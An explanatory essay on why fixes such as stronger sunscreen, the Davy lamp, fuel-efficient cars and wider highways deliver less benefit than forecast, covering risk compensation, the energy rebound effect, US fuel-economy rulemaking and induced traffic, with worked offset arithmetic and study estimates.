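# Why technical communities underestimate behavioural responses to their own safety fixes

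## What does it mean to underweight a behavioural response?

People often behave differently once a safety measure is in place. Its designers have to predict how much good it will do, and the easiest way is to assume that behaviour won't change. But drivers with better brakes may brake later, and a new flood wall can lead people to build houses on the low ground behind it. Researchers have studied such reactions for decades, under names such as the rebound effect in energy economics and risk compensation in road safety research. They still disagree about how large the reactions are, and about whether engineers, doctors and the designers of online platforms allow for them enough. The same question applies to AI developers, who now build safety measures of their own.

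Sunscreen is an everyday example. *Sunscreen use and duration of sun exposure* (Autier et al., 1999) reports a trial in which 87 French and Swiss volunteers aged 18 to 24 received a cream with a sun protection factor (SPF) of either 10 or 30 before their 1997 summer holidays. The SPF 30 group spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun and the SPF 10 group 58.2 hours, with about the same amount of sunburn in both. The volunteers weren't told which cream they had, so they cannot have been reacting to the labelled SPF. Presumably they stayed out longer with the stronger cream because their skin took longer to burn.

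Dupuy and colleagues (2005) got a different result in a larger trial, *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior*, which followed 367 people at four French seaside resorts for a week. The high-SPF group sunbathed no longer than the low-SPF group (12.9 hours against 14.6), and fewer of them burned (14% against 24%). The researchers allow that higher-SPF sunscreen may still lengthen exposure in some groups. People as young as Autier's volunteers may be one such group.

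### The terms and the arithmetic

A *fix* is a device, structure, drug, rule or tool that someone introduces to reduce a harm or a waste. A *behavioural response* is a change that the fix causes in what people, firms, organisms or AI models do. The *fixed-behaviour estimate* is the benefit the fix would bring if behaviour stayed the same. For the stronger cream, it is the drop in sunburn if people kept the same hours on the beach.

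*Exposure* is how many people, how much property or how much activity the hazard can reach. The United Nations disaster agency's glossary entry, UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), counts people, housing, infrastructure and production capacity in hazard-prone areas. For a sunbather the natural unit is hours, for a driver kilometres. Exposure matters here because harm is a product of three factors:

harm = exposure × probability × severity

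The formula is standard in road safety. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, expresses the expected number of injured people as the amount of traffic, times accidents per unit of traffic, times injuries per accident. Engineers usually design a fix to reduce the probability or severity of accidents, but a behavioural response can change any of the three factors.

The *offset* is the share of the fixed-behaviour estimate that the response cancels:

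offset = 1 − (actual benefit / fixed-behaviour estimate)

Suppose a fix halves the probability of an accident. If nobody changes their behaviour, harm falls by 50%. If exposure rises by half, harm is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its old level. It has fallen by only 25%, so the behavioural response has cancelled half the expected reduction, an offset of 50%. If exposure doubles, harm returns to its old level and the offset is 100%. An offset above 100% is a *backfire*, meaning that harm is greater than it would have been without the fix.

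The same growth in exposure offsets a much larger share of a weak fix's benefit than of a strong one's. If a fix cuts the probability of harm by a fraction p and exposure grows by a fraction e, the offset, or share of the benefit lost, is e(1 − p)/p. If exposure grows by 20%, a fix that cuts the probability by 90% loses about 2% of its benefit. A fix that cuts it by 10% has an offset of 180%, so harm rises by 8%. A planner therefore learns little from hearing that people "respond a bit" without also knowing how effective the fix was.

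*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals the expected change times (1 + f), so the offset is −f. Evans reviews two dozen changes to roads, vehicles and traffic rules and finds outcomes ranging from better than expected to perverse. In one test, drivers waiting at a crossing on closed roads had to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. With a more powerful engine, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. The extra acceleration had added 0.50 seconds of margin, so they used up 74% of it.

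Evans's example of backfire is a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit about twice as many people on the painted crossings, relative to the number crossing. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. That may well be right, but a city might also paint its more dangerous crossings first, and it is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing sites.

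The offset can also be negative, meaning that the behavioural response adds to the benefit. After the United States imposed a 55 mph speed limit in 1974, crash rates appear to have fallen on roads where the limit had not changed. Evans treats this only as a possibility, because so much else about traffic changed that year.

### Who responds

The people a fix protects are the most obvious ones to change their behaviour, but they can react only to what they notice. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users, such as beams inside car doors, that had produced a measurable reaction. Drivers can react to changes in brakes, tyres and headlights because they notice the difference within minutes.

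Protection also draws in new people, such as a family that moves to the flood plain once the levee is built, or a commuter who switches from the train to driving once the road is widened. They are easy to miss because a survey of existing residents or drivers will not include them.

Some people respond to a fix by trying to defeat it. A spammer whose messages no longer get through a filter will try other wordings until some do. A population of bacteria under an antibiotic also adapts, though without intent, because the drug kills the susceptible ones and the resistant ones multiply. In both cases the response can keep growing for as long as the fix is in use, so an offset measured in the first year may be much too low by the tenth. Drivers' response to new brakes, by contrast, probably levels off once they are used to them.

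People most often forget the response of the organisation that deploys the fix, which may be the most important one. An early example is the Davy lamp, which encloses its flame in wire gauze so that it does not ignite the gas in a coal mine. Miners in the north-east of England began using it in 1816. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, John Buddle (1829) told the House of Lords that he believed the lamp had reduced explosions of the kind he had described. Yet he put the average loss of life over 34 years, slightly less than half of them with the lamp, at "nearly about the same". He explained that owners were now working far more dangerous mines, which they could not possibly have worked without the lamp. On his account, the added danger came from the owners' decisions rather than from carelessness among the miners.

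Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, generalises this kind of story as the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to get more work done, faster. He quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that designers had meant much of the new equipment to ease the burden on its operators, but commanders used it to demand more of them. "Law" is a strong word for a pattern that Woods draws from observational studies, without measuring the offset. Still, it is a reason to look for the response in how organisations use an improvement, which a survey of how carefully miners handled their lamps would have missed entirely.

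### Three ways to get it wrong

A technical community can fail over a response in three ways, and its critics tend to run them together.

- The response was *unknown*. Nobody in the field had thought of it, or had any evidence for it, when the forecasters did their sums.
- The response was *omitted*. People in the field knew about it, and may have published on it, but the calculation had no term for it.
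- The response was *disregarded*. Somebody put a number on it, and the number had no weight in the decision.

Different evidence is needed to show that a response was unknown, omitted from the model, or disregarded in the decision. Showing that it was unknown requires a search of what the field had written before the forecast. An omission is visible in the model itself, while disregard is visible only in the record of the decision, if there is one.

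Road safety researchers have long had reason to expect behavioural responses. In 1949 the statistician R. J. Smeed, whom Evans quotes, thought that measures such as better roads would nearly always lead to some faster driving, though he saw no reason why this should cancel the whole gain. Yet in 2004 Nilsson found that researchers "seldom investigated or presented" the effect of safety measures on the amount of traffic, which looks like omission. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in climate science. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, describes the role of responses in changing hazard, exposure and vulnerability as "a new emphasis" of its sixth assessment. The parallel is loose, because the IPCC's "responses" include deliberate policy as well as unplanned reactions.

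The distinction between ignorance and omission matters because the remedies differ. More research reduces ignorance, but it does very little for an appraisal that already has the right estimate in an appendix. Knowledge can also be uneven within a community. Economists may have measured a response for twenty years while the engineers who write the forecasts have never read their work. The field as a whole has still omitted the response, although each engineer might sincerely call it ignorance.

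Disregard is the hardest of the three to establish because it resembles a legitimate decision to accept the response's effects. A planning board may read the estimate, decide that the extra journeys are worth the extra crashes, and build the road. Even if that decision is wrong, the board did give the response weight.

### A lost safety gain is not always a lost benefit

That planning board may even be right. People usually respond to a fix because responding gets them something they want. People who drive more can make more visits and choose from more jobs, and a flood plain that is safe in most years is often good land.

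Economists argue most firmly in the case of energy that an offsetting response isn't necessarily a loss. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014) consider replacing an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year with one that should use 10 fewer. If the owner and the market respond by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the offset, or rebound, is 10%. But the owner chose the extra cooling and presumably values it. On their account, the response leaves society worse off only if the costs to others, such as pollution, exceed what the user gains. They call it a misconception to treat the rebound itself as harmful, and think policies to suppress it are likely to do more harm than good.

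The argument depends on the responder knowing the risk and bearing most of it. The Davy lamp fits neither condition well. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east fell steeply after 1815, having risen just as steeply before. Total deaths could therefore stay level while deaths per ton fell, and Buddle told the Lords that the newly opened and reopened pits yielded the best coal. Owners and customers plainly gained. The miners bore the added danger, and Buddle also testified that there was not enough work for them, which makes it hard to see their going down as much of a free choice.

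Evans has a different doubt, about whether drivers weigh risk against time at all, as economic models of driving assume. He watched people leaving work wait for a slow lift when the stairs were quicker, then amble to their cars. He could not believe that the same people, when driving, were accepting a greater risk of death to save a few seconds. If he is right, the extra speed that a safer car permits may be worth rather little to the driver.

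An offset measures how much of the promised reduction in harm did not happen. Whether the fix was a mistake depends on what people gained in exchange and who bore the remaining harm.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a community underweighted a response requires a forecast from before the fix, a measured outcome, and an estimate of what would have happened without the fix. Critics often have only the first two. UKERC's *The Rebound Effect* (2007) reports that actual energy savings generally fall short of engineers' estimates, and that greater use is "one explanation". Bad installation could also cause a shortfall, as could overestimating how well the machine itself performs.

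The sunscreen trials show how easily people can blame a behavioural response for more than it caused. In the laboratory, an SPF 30 cream lets through about a third as much burning radiation as an SPF 10 cream. The SPF 30 group in the first trial stayed out a quarter longer, but their skin should still have received only roughly 40% of the other group's dose. The extra time alone therefore cannot explain why they did not get less sunburn. Thin application may explain much of the rest. According to the review *Possible Explanations for Rising Melanoma Rates Despite Increased Sunscreen Use*, people typically apply a fifth to a third of the amount needed for the full rating. The analysis included only 86 people, so chance may also have contributed.

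The choice of measure matters just as much, because a response that is clear in one measure can almost disappear in another. Autier, Doré and colleagues (2000), in *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, repeated the experiment and gave most of the volunteers a meter to set down beside them while they sunbathed. The median daily sunbathing time was again about 25% longer in the SPF 30 group, but the meters recorded almost identical totals of burning ultraviolet in the two groups over the whole holiday.

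Randomised trials at least show what happens without the fix, which historical records seldom do. Deaths in the north-eastern pits were climbing fast before 1815, so a level toll afterwards might mean that the lamp saved a great many lives. But if Buddle was right that the most dangerous pits would have stayed shut without the lamp, it might have saved very few.

The sunscreen trials can test for a behavioural response, but they don't include a forecast, so they can't show that dermatologists neglected it. Dermatologists had in fact suspected a response and looked for it. A large offset isn't evidence of underweighting if forecasters predicted it. If they predicted a 50% offset and the result was 5%, they overweighted the response.

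It would also be unfair to demand that forecasters predict the size of a response precisely. Evans thought it could be determined only after the fix is in use, and then with difficulty. But a forecaster who leaves the response out is still guessing that the offset will be exactly zero. Evans considered this "exceedingly improbable" for any change that road users notice, though he put the offset for seat-belt laws close to zero.

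## Why do more efficient machines save less fuel than engineers calculate?

In the 1860s many people in Britain hoped that better engines would make the country's coal last. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes the belief that coal could do many times more work while consumption stayed level or fell. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons called this belief "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that if engines needed less coal, steam power would become cheaper, industry would find more uses for it, and the country would burn more coal than before.

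Jevons's most striking example was the Scottish iron industry. Between 1830 and 1863 the ironworks cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total consumption rose tenfold, so output must have grown about thirtyfold. With the old furnaces, coal use would have risen in step with output, so the saving backfired only if output would otherwise have grown less than tenfold. Perhaps it would have, but the railways were going to need a lot of iron anyway. John Maynard Keynes later found Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", as Clark and Foster (2001) report in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*.

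The dispute revived in 1980, when governments were starting to require more efficient appliances. The economist J. Daniel Khazzoom objected in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances* that engineers were calculating the savings as if people would use an efficient appliance no more than an inefficient one. Amory Lovins, a physicist who promoted efficiency as a cheaper alternative to new power stations, replied in the same journal in 1988 that the effect was negligible for household appliances. Electricity is, after all, a small part of the cost of a load of washing once the owner's time is counted.

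A later field trial suggests that Khazzoom was right that people use efficient machines more, but that Lovins was closer to right about how much more. In *Durable Goods and Residential Demand for Energy and Water*, Davis (2008) found that households in a small Kansas town washed 5.6% more clothes after receiving free efficient washing machines.

The British economist Leonard Brookes argued in 1990 that efficiency makes a whole economy more productive, and that a more productive economy uses more energy. A trial of washing machines can't test this broader claim. Harry Saunders named it the "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate" in 1992 and showed that, in standard models of economic growth, efficiency gains can increase total energy use, an outcome called backfire, depending on how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and capital.

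### From one car to the whole economy

The *direct* rebound is greater use of the machine that has become cheaper to run. Suppose a car's fuel use per mile falls by 20%. If the price of fuel stays the same, the fuel cost of each mile also falls by 20%. Suppose too that the elasticity of miles driven with respect to that cost is −0.1, so that a 1% fall in cost leads to about 0.1% more driving. Then, relative to the old levels:

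miles driven = 0.8^(−0.1) ≈ 1.023

fuel used = 0.8 × 1.023 ≈ 0.818

The owner drives about 2.3% more and uses 18.2% less fuel, instead of the 20% less estimated by assuming that driving would not change. The rebound is 1 − 18.2/20, or about 9%. For small improvements, the rebound is close to the elasticity without its minus sign, so economists often treat the two as the same number. Direct rebound alone produces backfire only if the elasticity is more negative than −1.

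The *indirect* rebound comes from spending the money saved. An owner who used to spend $2,000 a year on fuel now spends $364 less. If the owner spends all of that on things that take a tenth as much energy per dollar as petrol, those purchases use as much energy as $36 of petrol, which cancels another 9% of the $400 saving the engineer calculated.

That assumes the better car costs no more than the old one. If its extra cost takes $300 of the $364, the owner has only $64 left to spend and the indirect rebound falls below 2%. Jevons thought it "a great oversight" to ignore the higher cost of an improved engine, in a passage reproduced in *Quotes, data and comments*. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner also distinguish free improvements from those that regulation makes buyers pay for.

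The *economy-wide* rebound includes both of these, plus effects on people who never bought the efficient machine. When many drivers need less fuel, the price of fuel may fall, and others will then buy more. Cheaper energy services can also speed up growth and make new products worth selling, as Jevons and Brookes expected.

A forecaster can easily leave such effects out, sometimes with good reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US fuel-economy standards, assumes that changes in American demand do not move fuel prices. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that world supply adjusts readily, while admitting that prices would move very slightly. If the agency is right about supply, ignoring this part of the rebound introduces very little error, but this reasoning does not cover the effect on growth.

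### How large is the rebound?

Even the direct rebound is hard to measure, because people with long commutes have a good reason to buy economical cars. A simple comparison of drivers would mistake the effect of the commute for an effect of the car. To address this, Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, estimated driving, car ownership and fuel efficiency together, using data on US states from 1966 to 2001. Under average conditions for the period, the rebound was 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run. At the incomes and fuel costs of 1997 to 2001, it was only 2.2% in the short run and 10.7% in the long run.

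Rising incomes caused most of that decline, plausibly because better-paid people put a higher value on their time, which makes fuel a smaller part of a trip's total cost. With fuel prices 58% higher, the long-run estimate also rose, to 15.3%. An analyst who expects higher fuel prices can therefore get a noticeably larger rebound from the same model.

Hymel and Small (2014) added data up to 2009. They again found that the rebound shrinks as incomes rise, but it had shifted up by about 2.5 percentage points after 2002. Drivers reacted much more strongly to increases in fuel cost than to decreases. Since better efficiency lowers fuel cost, estimates that average the two reactions may overstate the rebound.

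Most studies also assume that drivers respond to better fuel economy exactly as they would to cheaper petrol. Greene's *Rebound 2007* tested for the two responses separately in US national data for 1966 to 2007. It found that petrol prices clearly affected driving, but found no support for a direct effect of fuel efficiency. This suggests that drivers notice petrol prices more readily than gradual improvements in miles per gallon, although four decades of national totals are too little data to rule out a rebound.

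Regulation may also change the car itself. *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled* (West et al., 2017) studied Cash for Clunkers, a 2009 US programme that paid people to trade in inefficient cars for more efficient ones. It compared households whose old cars fell just on either side of the eligibility limit. The eligible households bought cars that were cheaper to run but smaller and less powerful, and drove no more than the others.

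Results from other countries can be very different. Frondel, Peters and Vance (2008) estimated a rebound of 57% to 67% from German household travel diaries. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner's review (2016) put most direct estimates at roughly 5% to 40%. The lower part of that range seems the better guess for US drivers.

Researchers disagree more sharply about the effect on the whole economy. Gillingham, Kotchen, Rapson and Wagner (2013) argued in a comment in *Nature*, *The Rebound Effect Is Overplayed*, that talk of backfire distracts from policies that work. In their view, consumers' responses reduce the expected savings by 5% to 30%, and the total reduction, including effects on the wider economy, is no more than 60%, so at least 40% of the expected savings remain.

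In *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects*, Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of whole economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. A figure just over half would still fit under a ceiling of 60%, so the disagreement is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests. The reviewers were more concerned about forecasts, because the models that produce global energy scenarios omit many of the mechanisms behind rebound and so may underestimate future energy demand.

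This is omission in the previous section's sense, because energy economists had been publishing on these mechanisms for decades. How much energy the forecasts have missed is less certain. Many economy-wide estimates come from simulations whose results depend heavily on how easily the modeller lets firms substitute energy for other inputs. Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021) tried to avoid this by estimating the effect statistically from US data, and found a rebound of around 100% after four years. But their model has to separate efficiency improvements from everything else that changes energy use. The evidence for a large economy-wide rebound is serious but much weaker than the evidence for a small direct rebound among American drivers.

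### When the engineers' model is at fault

Savings also fall short for reasons other than behaviour. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) ran a randomised study of the Weatherization Assistance Program among about 30,000 households in Michigan. The program pays for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in low-income Americans' homes.

The researchers could not refuse the programme to eligible families, so they randomised the encouragement to apply. Recruiters visited and telephoned about a quarter of the households, chosen at random, and helped them with the paperwork. Although the upgrade was free, only about 6% of these households had their homes weatherised, compared with under 1% of the rest. The researchers divided the difference in energy use between the two groups by the difference in the share weatherised, which gave the effect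 of the work on households that had it done because of the encouragement.

Weatherisation cut these households' energy use by roughly 10% to 20%. The engineering model that the programme used to choose the work had projected more than three times the measured savings. With those figures, the offset formula gives more than two thirds, and a reader might conclude that the families had turned up the heating.

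The researchers compared indoor temperatures in weatherised and unweatherised homes and found no significant difference. Warmer rooms are the most obvious form that rebound could take, so most of the shortfall probably had other causes. However, the small number of upgraded homes makes it hard to rule out a modest response.

Christensen and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2023), broke down a similar shortfall in Illinois by cause. Errors in the engineering model, notably overestimated savings from wall insulation, explained up to 41% of it. Differences in the quality of the work explained 43%, and rebound explained only 6%.

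The offset formula depends on an estimate of what a programme would save if behaviour stayed fixed. If that estimate is three times too high, the formula will show a large rebound even when nobody has changed their behaviour. In Illinois, the remedy would be a better model of walls and better-trained installers, and a more sophisticated theory of householders would help very little.

### The rebound in US fuel-economy rules

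US regulators have included rebound in their calculations for years. For its December 2025 proposal to loosen the standards, NHTSA assumed a rebound of 15%, meaning that a 10% improvement in a new car's fuel economy leads to 1.5% more driving in every year of its life. The analysis counts the extra trips as a benefit to the driver. It also counts the congestion, noise and pollution that they impose on other people, as well as the added crashes. (Driving also increases when a road becomes faster, which is the subject of the next section.)

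The agency also models how some people keep their old cars for longer because stricter standards make new ones more expensive. The older cars use more fuel and are less safe. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) describes a test of one behavioural assumption. The agency ran its model forward from the car fleets of earlier years and compared the results with the cars that manufacturers went on to sell. The results were closest when the agency assumed that buyers want fuel-saving technology to pay for itself within 36 months.

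NHTSA clearly knows that people respond, but the size of the response is disputed, and the official figure has changed with the party in power. The Obama administration's rules of 2010 and 2012, which tightened the standards, assumed a rebound of 10%. The first Trump administration doubled the figure to 20% in the 2020 rule that loosened them. President Biden ordered a review of that rule, which led to stricter standards and a return to 10% in NHTSA (2022). The 2024 rule kept that figure, and the second Trump administration's proposal raised it to 15%.

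Raising the assumed rebound effect from 10% to 20% lowers the estimated fuel savings by only a ninth, because 80% of the fixed-behaviour estimate remains instead of 90%. But it doubles the estimated extra driving, and so doubles the crashes and congestion that the analysis attributes to that driving. A high assumed rebound therefore makes strict standards look more dangerous and lets the agency credit looser ones with safer, less congested roads.

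In estimating crash costs, NHTSA also assumes that drivers take into account 90% of the added crash risk when they decide to travel more, so it treats only the remaining 10% as a cost they overlook. If Evans was right to doubt that drivers weigh risk this way, 90% is probably too high.

Both sides had some evidence for their numbers. Small and Van Dender's long-run estimates run from about 11% to 22%, depending on the incomes and fuel prices assumed. The regulators behind the 2020 rule gave weight to a wide range of studies, including older and foreign ones with high estimates. In *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (2020), Gillingham argued for relying on the best recent American evidence and arrived at about 10%. He seems to have had the better case, since the rule applied to new cars in a country where the rebound had apparently been shrinking.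 Still, each change in the figure from 2020 onwards supported the policy the administration of the day wanted, which is hard to explain by the literature alone.

The stakes grew in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). In September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration signed the final version of its looser fuel economy rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). Regulators now expect the average new vehicle of model year 2031 to get 34.9 miles per gallon, down from the 50.4 they projected earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

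## Why does traffic return after a highway is widened?

A driver's time on a trip is usually worth more than the fuel, so a faster road should increase driving more than a more fuel-efficient car does. In *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962), the economist Anthony Downs argued that rush-hour congestion on urban commuter expressways rises to meet the road's maximum capacity. If he is right, adding lanes will not end rush-hour jams, because more people will drive at rush hour.

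### How the new lanes fill

In a later article for the transport magazine ACCESS, Downs imagined a freeway where traffic crawls for at least half an hour every morning until its capacity is doubled overnight. The next day the same drivers have twice the room and move quickly, but other travellers soon hear about it. People who had been travelling early or late to avoid the jam go back to the hour they prefer. Others switch from parallel routes, and some stop taking the bus or train. Downs called this "triple convergence" and expected it to make the peak as congested as before.

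These drivers all take up room on the freeway, but only some of them add to the total amount of driving. Induced travel is the net increase in driving across the whole network, so it includes the former train passenger but not someone who has only changed routes or left home an hour later.

A faster road also leads people to make trips they would otherwise have skipped, and to travel farther. In a 2003 ACCESS article, the planning researcher Robert Cervero gives the example of a shopper who gives up the expensive shop two miles away for a Walmart ten miles away. Over the following years, developers build offices, shopping centres and housing along the improved road, and the people who use them drive. Part of this response can start well before the road opens, because some developers seek building permits in advance.

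The increase in driving after a highway is widened grows with time. *Induced Travel Primer* (Handy and Volker, 2025) reports that 10% more lane-miles lead to roughly 3% to 8% more driving within three years, and that estimates for three to ten years centre on about 10%.

### How much relief remains

Suppose a city adds 10% to its highway lanes. If nobody drives more, traffic per lane falls to 1/1.10 of its old level, a drop of 9.1%. If the elasticity is 0.8, driving grows by about 8%, and

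traffic per lane = 1.08 / 1.10 ≈ 0.982

The drop is only 1.8%, so the offset is 1 − 1.8/9.1, or 80%. On this measure, the offset always equals the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.3 leaves 70% of the expected relief, and an elasticity of 1 leaves none.

On a road close to its capacity, however, even a small drop in traffic per lane can save a noticeable amount of time. If new traffic completely offsets the added capacity and the peak is no faster than before, it may still be shorter, and the road can carry more vehicles each hour, as Downs told the US Senate in *Testimony On Peak-Hour Traffic Congestion* (2002).

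### Which came first, the lanes or the traffic?

Highway departments try to build where they expect traffic, so a city may have both many lanes and many cars only because its planners predicted demand correctly. Cervero called this effect "induced investment" and argued that most studies of induced travel had not dealt with it properly. He pointed to research on two tollways near Chicago, where the population had grown more than a decade before construction.

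Cervero and Mark Hansen tried to estimate together how much new road capacity increases traffic and how much traffic leads to new capacity, using about twenty years of data on 34 Californian counties. They found that 10% more lane-miles was associated with 6% more driving in the near term, and 10% more traffic with 3% more capacity. Traffic did lead to road building, but there was still a good deal of induced travel after accounting for this.

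*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) offers the best answer so far to the problem of cause and effect. Duranton and Turner studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. To isolate the effect of roads, they needed a reason why some cities had more highway than others that was unrelated to how much residents now want to drive.

"The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion" uses three old maps to test whether having more highway leads to more traffic. The maps show the 1947 interstate plan, which was meant to connect the main cities and serve national defence; the railways of 1898; and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Modern highways often follow these routes, which were not chosen to serve today's commuters. The paper uses the maps to predict how much highway each city would have, then tests whether cities with more predicted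 highway had more traffic, allowing for population and geography.

The resulting elasticity was 1.03. A simple comparison between cities had given 0.86, and a comparison of changes within cities over time had given 1.00. If busy cities had been attracting more lanes, using the old maps should have lowered the estimate. Instead it rose slightly, which suggests that, if anything, the country had been building more highway where demand for driving was weaker.

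The figure is approximate. Its margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.25, and using the expedition routes alone gives an estimate of only 0.75. The method would also give a wrong figure if the old routes affect driving today other than through highways, for instance by having shaped where people live. The researchers controlled for many such influences but could not rule them all out.

The result also applies only to interstates. The old maps did not predict other major urban roads well, so the researchers had to rely on simple comparisons for those, which gave elasticities of 0.67 to 0.89. *Exploring the Induced Travel Effects from Minor Arterials, Auxiliary Lanes, and Interchanges* (Volker, Kim and Hernandez Rios, 2025) notes that earlier reviews found little evidence on the size of the effect for smaller roads, such as minor arterials.

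Duranton and Turner also tried to work out where the new interstate traffic came from:

| Source of the new traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19% to 29% |
| More driving by households | 9% to 39% |
| People moving to the area | 5% to 21% |
| Diversion from other roads | 0% to 10% |

Drivers changing routes contribute rather little to the increase, although they are prominent in Downs's account. The breakdown is rough, though. The four sources explain the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range, and the midpoints add up to only about two-thirds of it.

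By the same logic, if a new bus service frees up road space by taking some drivers off the highway, others should take their place. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that cities with more buses had less traffic on their interstates. They again needed a predictor unrelated to current traffic, and used each city's vote for George McGovern in the 1972 presidential election, since places that supported him went on to provide more buses. They admit this is a weaker instrument than the old maps.

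### How much of the traffic would have come anyway

Even when the elasticity is near 1, most traffic growth can have causes other than new lanes. Between 1983 and 2003, the average metropolitan area in Duranton and Turner's data gained about 12% more interstate lanes, while its interstate traffic more than doubled. By their estimate, the extra lanes account for about an eighth of that growth. Most of the rest would have come anyway, and without the extra lanes it would have slowed traffic even more. A highway that is jammed again ten years after its widening may therefore be less jammed than it would have been without the new lanes, but a before-and-after comparison can't show this.

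Cervero tried to separate traffic growth caused by widening from growth with other causes along individual roads. He followed 24 Californian freeway expansions from 1980 to 1994, tracing how added lanes affected speeds, how speeds affected traffic, and how both affected building permits within four miles. Six to eight years after an expansion, traffic had absorbed about 80% of the new capacity. He attributed half of this to the expansion and half to outside causes such as rising incomes and population. That gives an elasticity of about 0.4, or an offset of 40%.

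Some of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may come from what counts as an outside cause. In earlier work, Duranton and Turner had estimated that a 10% larger road network raises a metropolitan area's population by 1.3% over ten years and 2% over twenty, so the roads may have caused part of the growth that Cervero treated as external. He also studied single corridors, where the effect depends heavily on how congested the road already was. A new lane on an empty stretch saves no time, so he would not expect it to attract traffic. The estimate near 1 has stronger support for interstates across a whole metropolitan area, but a figure well below 1 remains quite possible for a particular freeway.

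### What the new trips are worth

Cervero also objected that studies of induced travel leave out a highway's other benefits, such as higher productivity or the chance to live in a suburb. Economists make a similar objection about the rebound effect.

The argument that widening benefits drivers gets weaker as the elasticity approaches 1. If traffic per lane returns to its old level, the road is about as slow as it used to be. It can fill up again only if many people find the trip barely worth making at that speed, and those people gain little by making it. Economists would say that the demand curve for travel is nearly flat, and Duranton and Turner show that their result implies this under a fairly simple assumption about the cost of driving.

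Firms that move goods by truck may gain more. Duranton and Turner's estimates suggest that trucking responds to new highways at least as strongly as other traffic. But the economist John Fernald, whom they cite, found that the interstate system's effect on productivity declined markedly over time, so the gains from the first highways are a poor guide to the gains from another lane.

The extra driving also means more pollution for other people, and more crashes unless the new road is safe enough to offset it. A widening can still be worth its cost. But Californian agencies often justify widenings as a way to relieve congestion, and sometimes as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the extra driving cancels those benefits.

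### How a traffic model leaves out the new drivers

Planners have traditionally forecast traffic with a four-step model, which divides a region into zones and works through these questions:

1. *Trip generation*: how many trips start and end in each zone?
2. *Trip distribution*: which starting points go with which destinations?
3. *Mode choice*: how many people drive, and how many take the bus, cycle or walk?
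4. *Route assignment*: which roads do the drivers use?

*Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* explains that the first three steps establish the demand for travel and the last one loads it onto the network. The model calculates congestion only in the last step, so the planner has to begin with assumed travel times. Unless the planner feeds the calculated times back into the earlier steps and reruns them, the table of trips between zones stays the same whether or not anyone widens the road.

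Suppose the table contains 5,000 morning trips from a suburb to downtown. If the freeway is widened, the model can assign more of those trips to it but cannot add new ones. The forecast will show the same people making the same trips faster, which is the fixed-behaviour estimate. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) warns that a fixed table "can strain credibility" over 20 to 30 years, and uses induced demand as its example. It also describes a version in which demand varies with travel time, which can be more accurate but is harder to calibrate.

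*Assessment of California MPO Travel Demand Forecasting Models* (Handy, Kim and Byrd, 2024) examined the models of California's 18 regional planning agencies. Of the nine that used the four-step method, most fed congested travel times back into the choice of destination and some into the choice of mode, but none into the number of trips.

Four-step models also generally assign a fixed share of the day's trips to the rush hour, although some people avoid a bad jam by travelling earlier or later. By ignoring this, planners can overstate how bad congestion will get if they don't widen the road. The assumption of fixed behaviour may then favour the project twice, because the forecast for the widened road also leaves out the extra traffic that would fill the new lanes.

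Seven of the agencies had moved to activity-based models, which simulate the days of individual households. In nearly all of these models, travel times affect how many trips people make and when. But only the San Francisco Bay Area's agency fully linked its travel model to a model of where homes and businesses locate. Planners have commonly used the same map of future development to forecast traffic with and without the wider road. Handy and Volker cite tests by Caroline Rodier in 2004, in which leaving out the effect on land use exaggerated the reduction in travel time by as much as 236%.

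Consultants for Butte County, in the north of the state, found that their model predicted less induced travel than published elasticities implied. They defended the low estimate by arguing that a rural county has little congestion, so nobody is putting off trips they would make on a wider road. Cervero's reasoning gives this some support. But the number of trips in the model does not depend on travel time, so the model would have produced no extra trips even if the roads had been congested.

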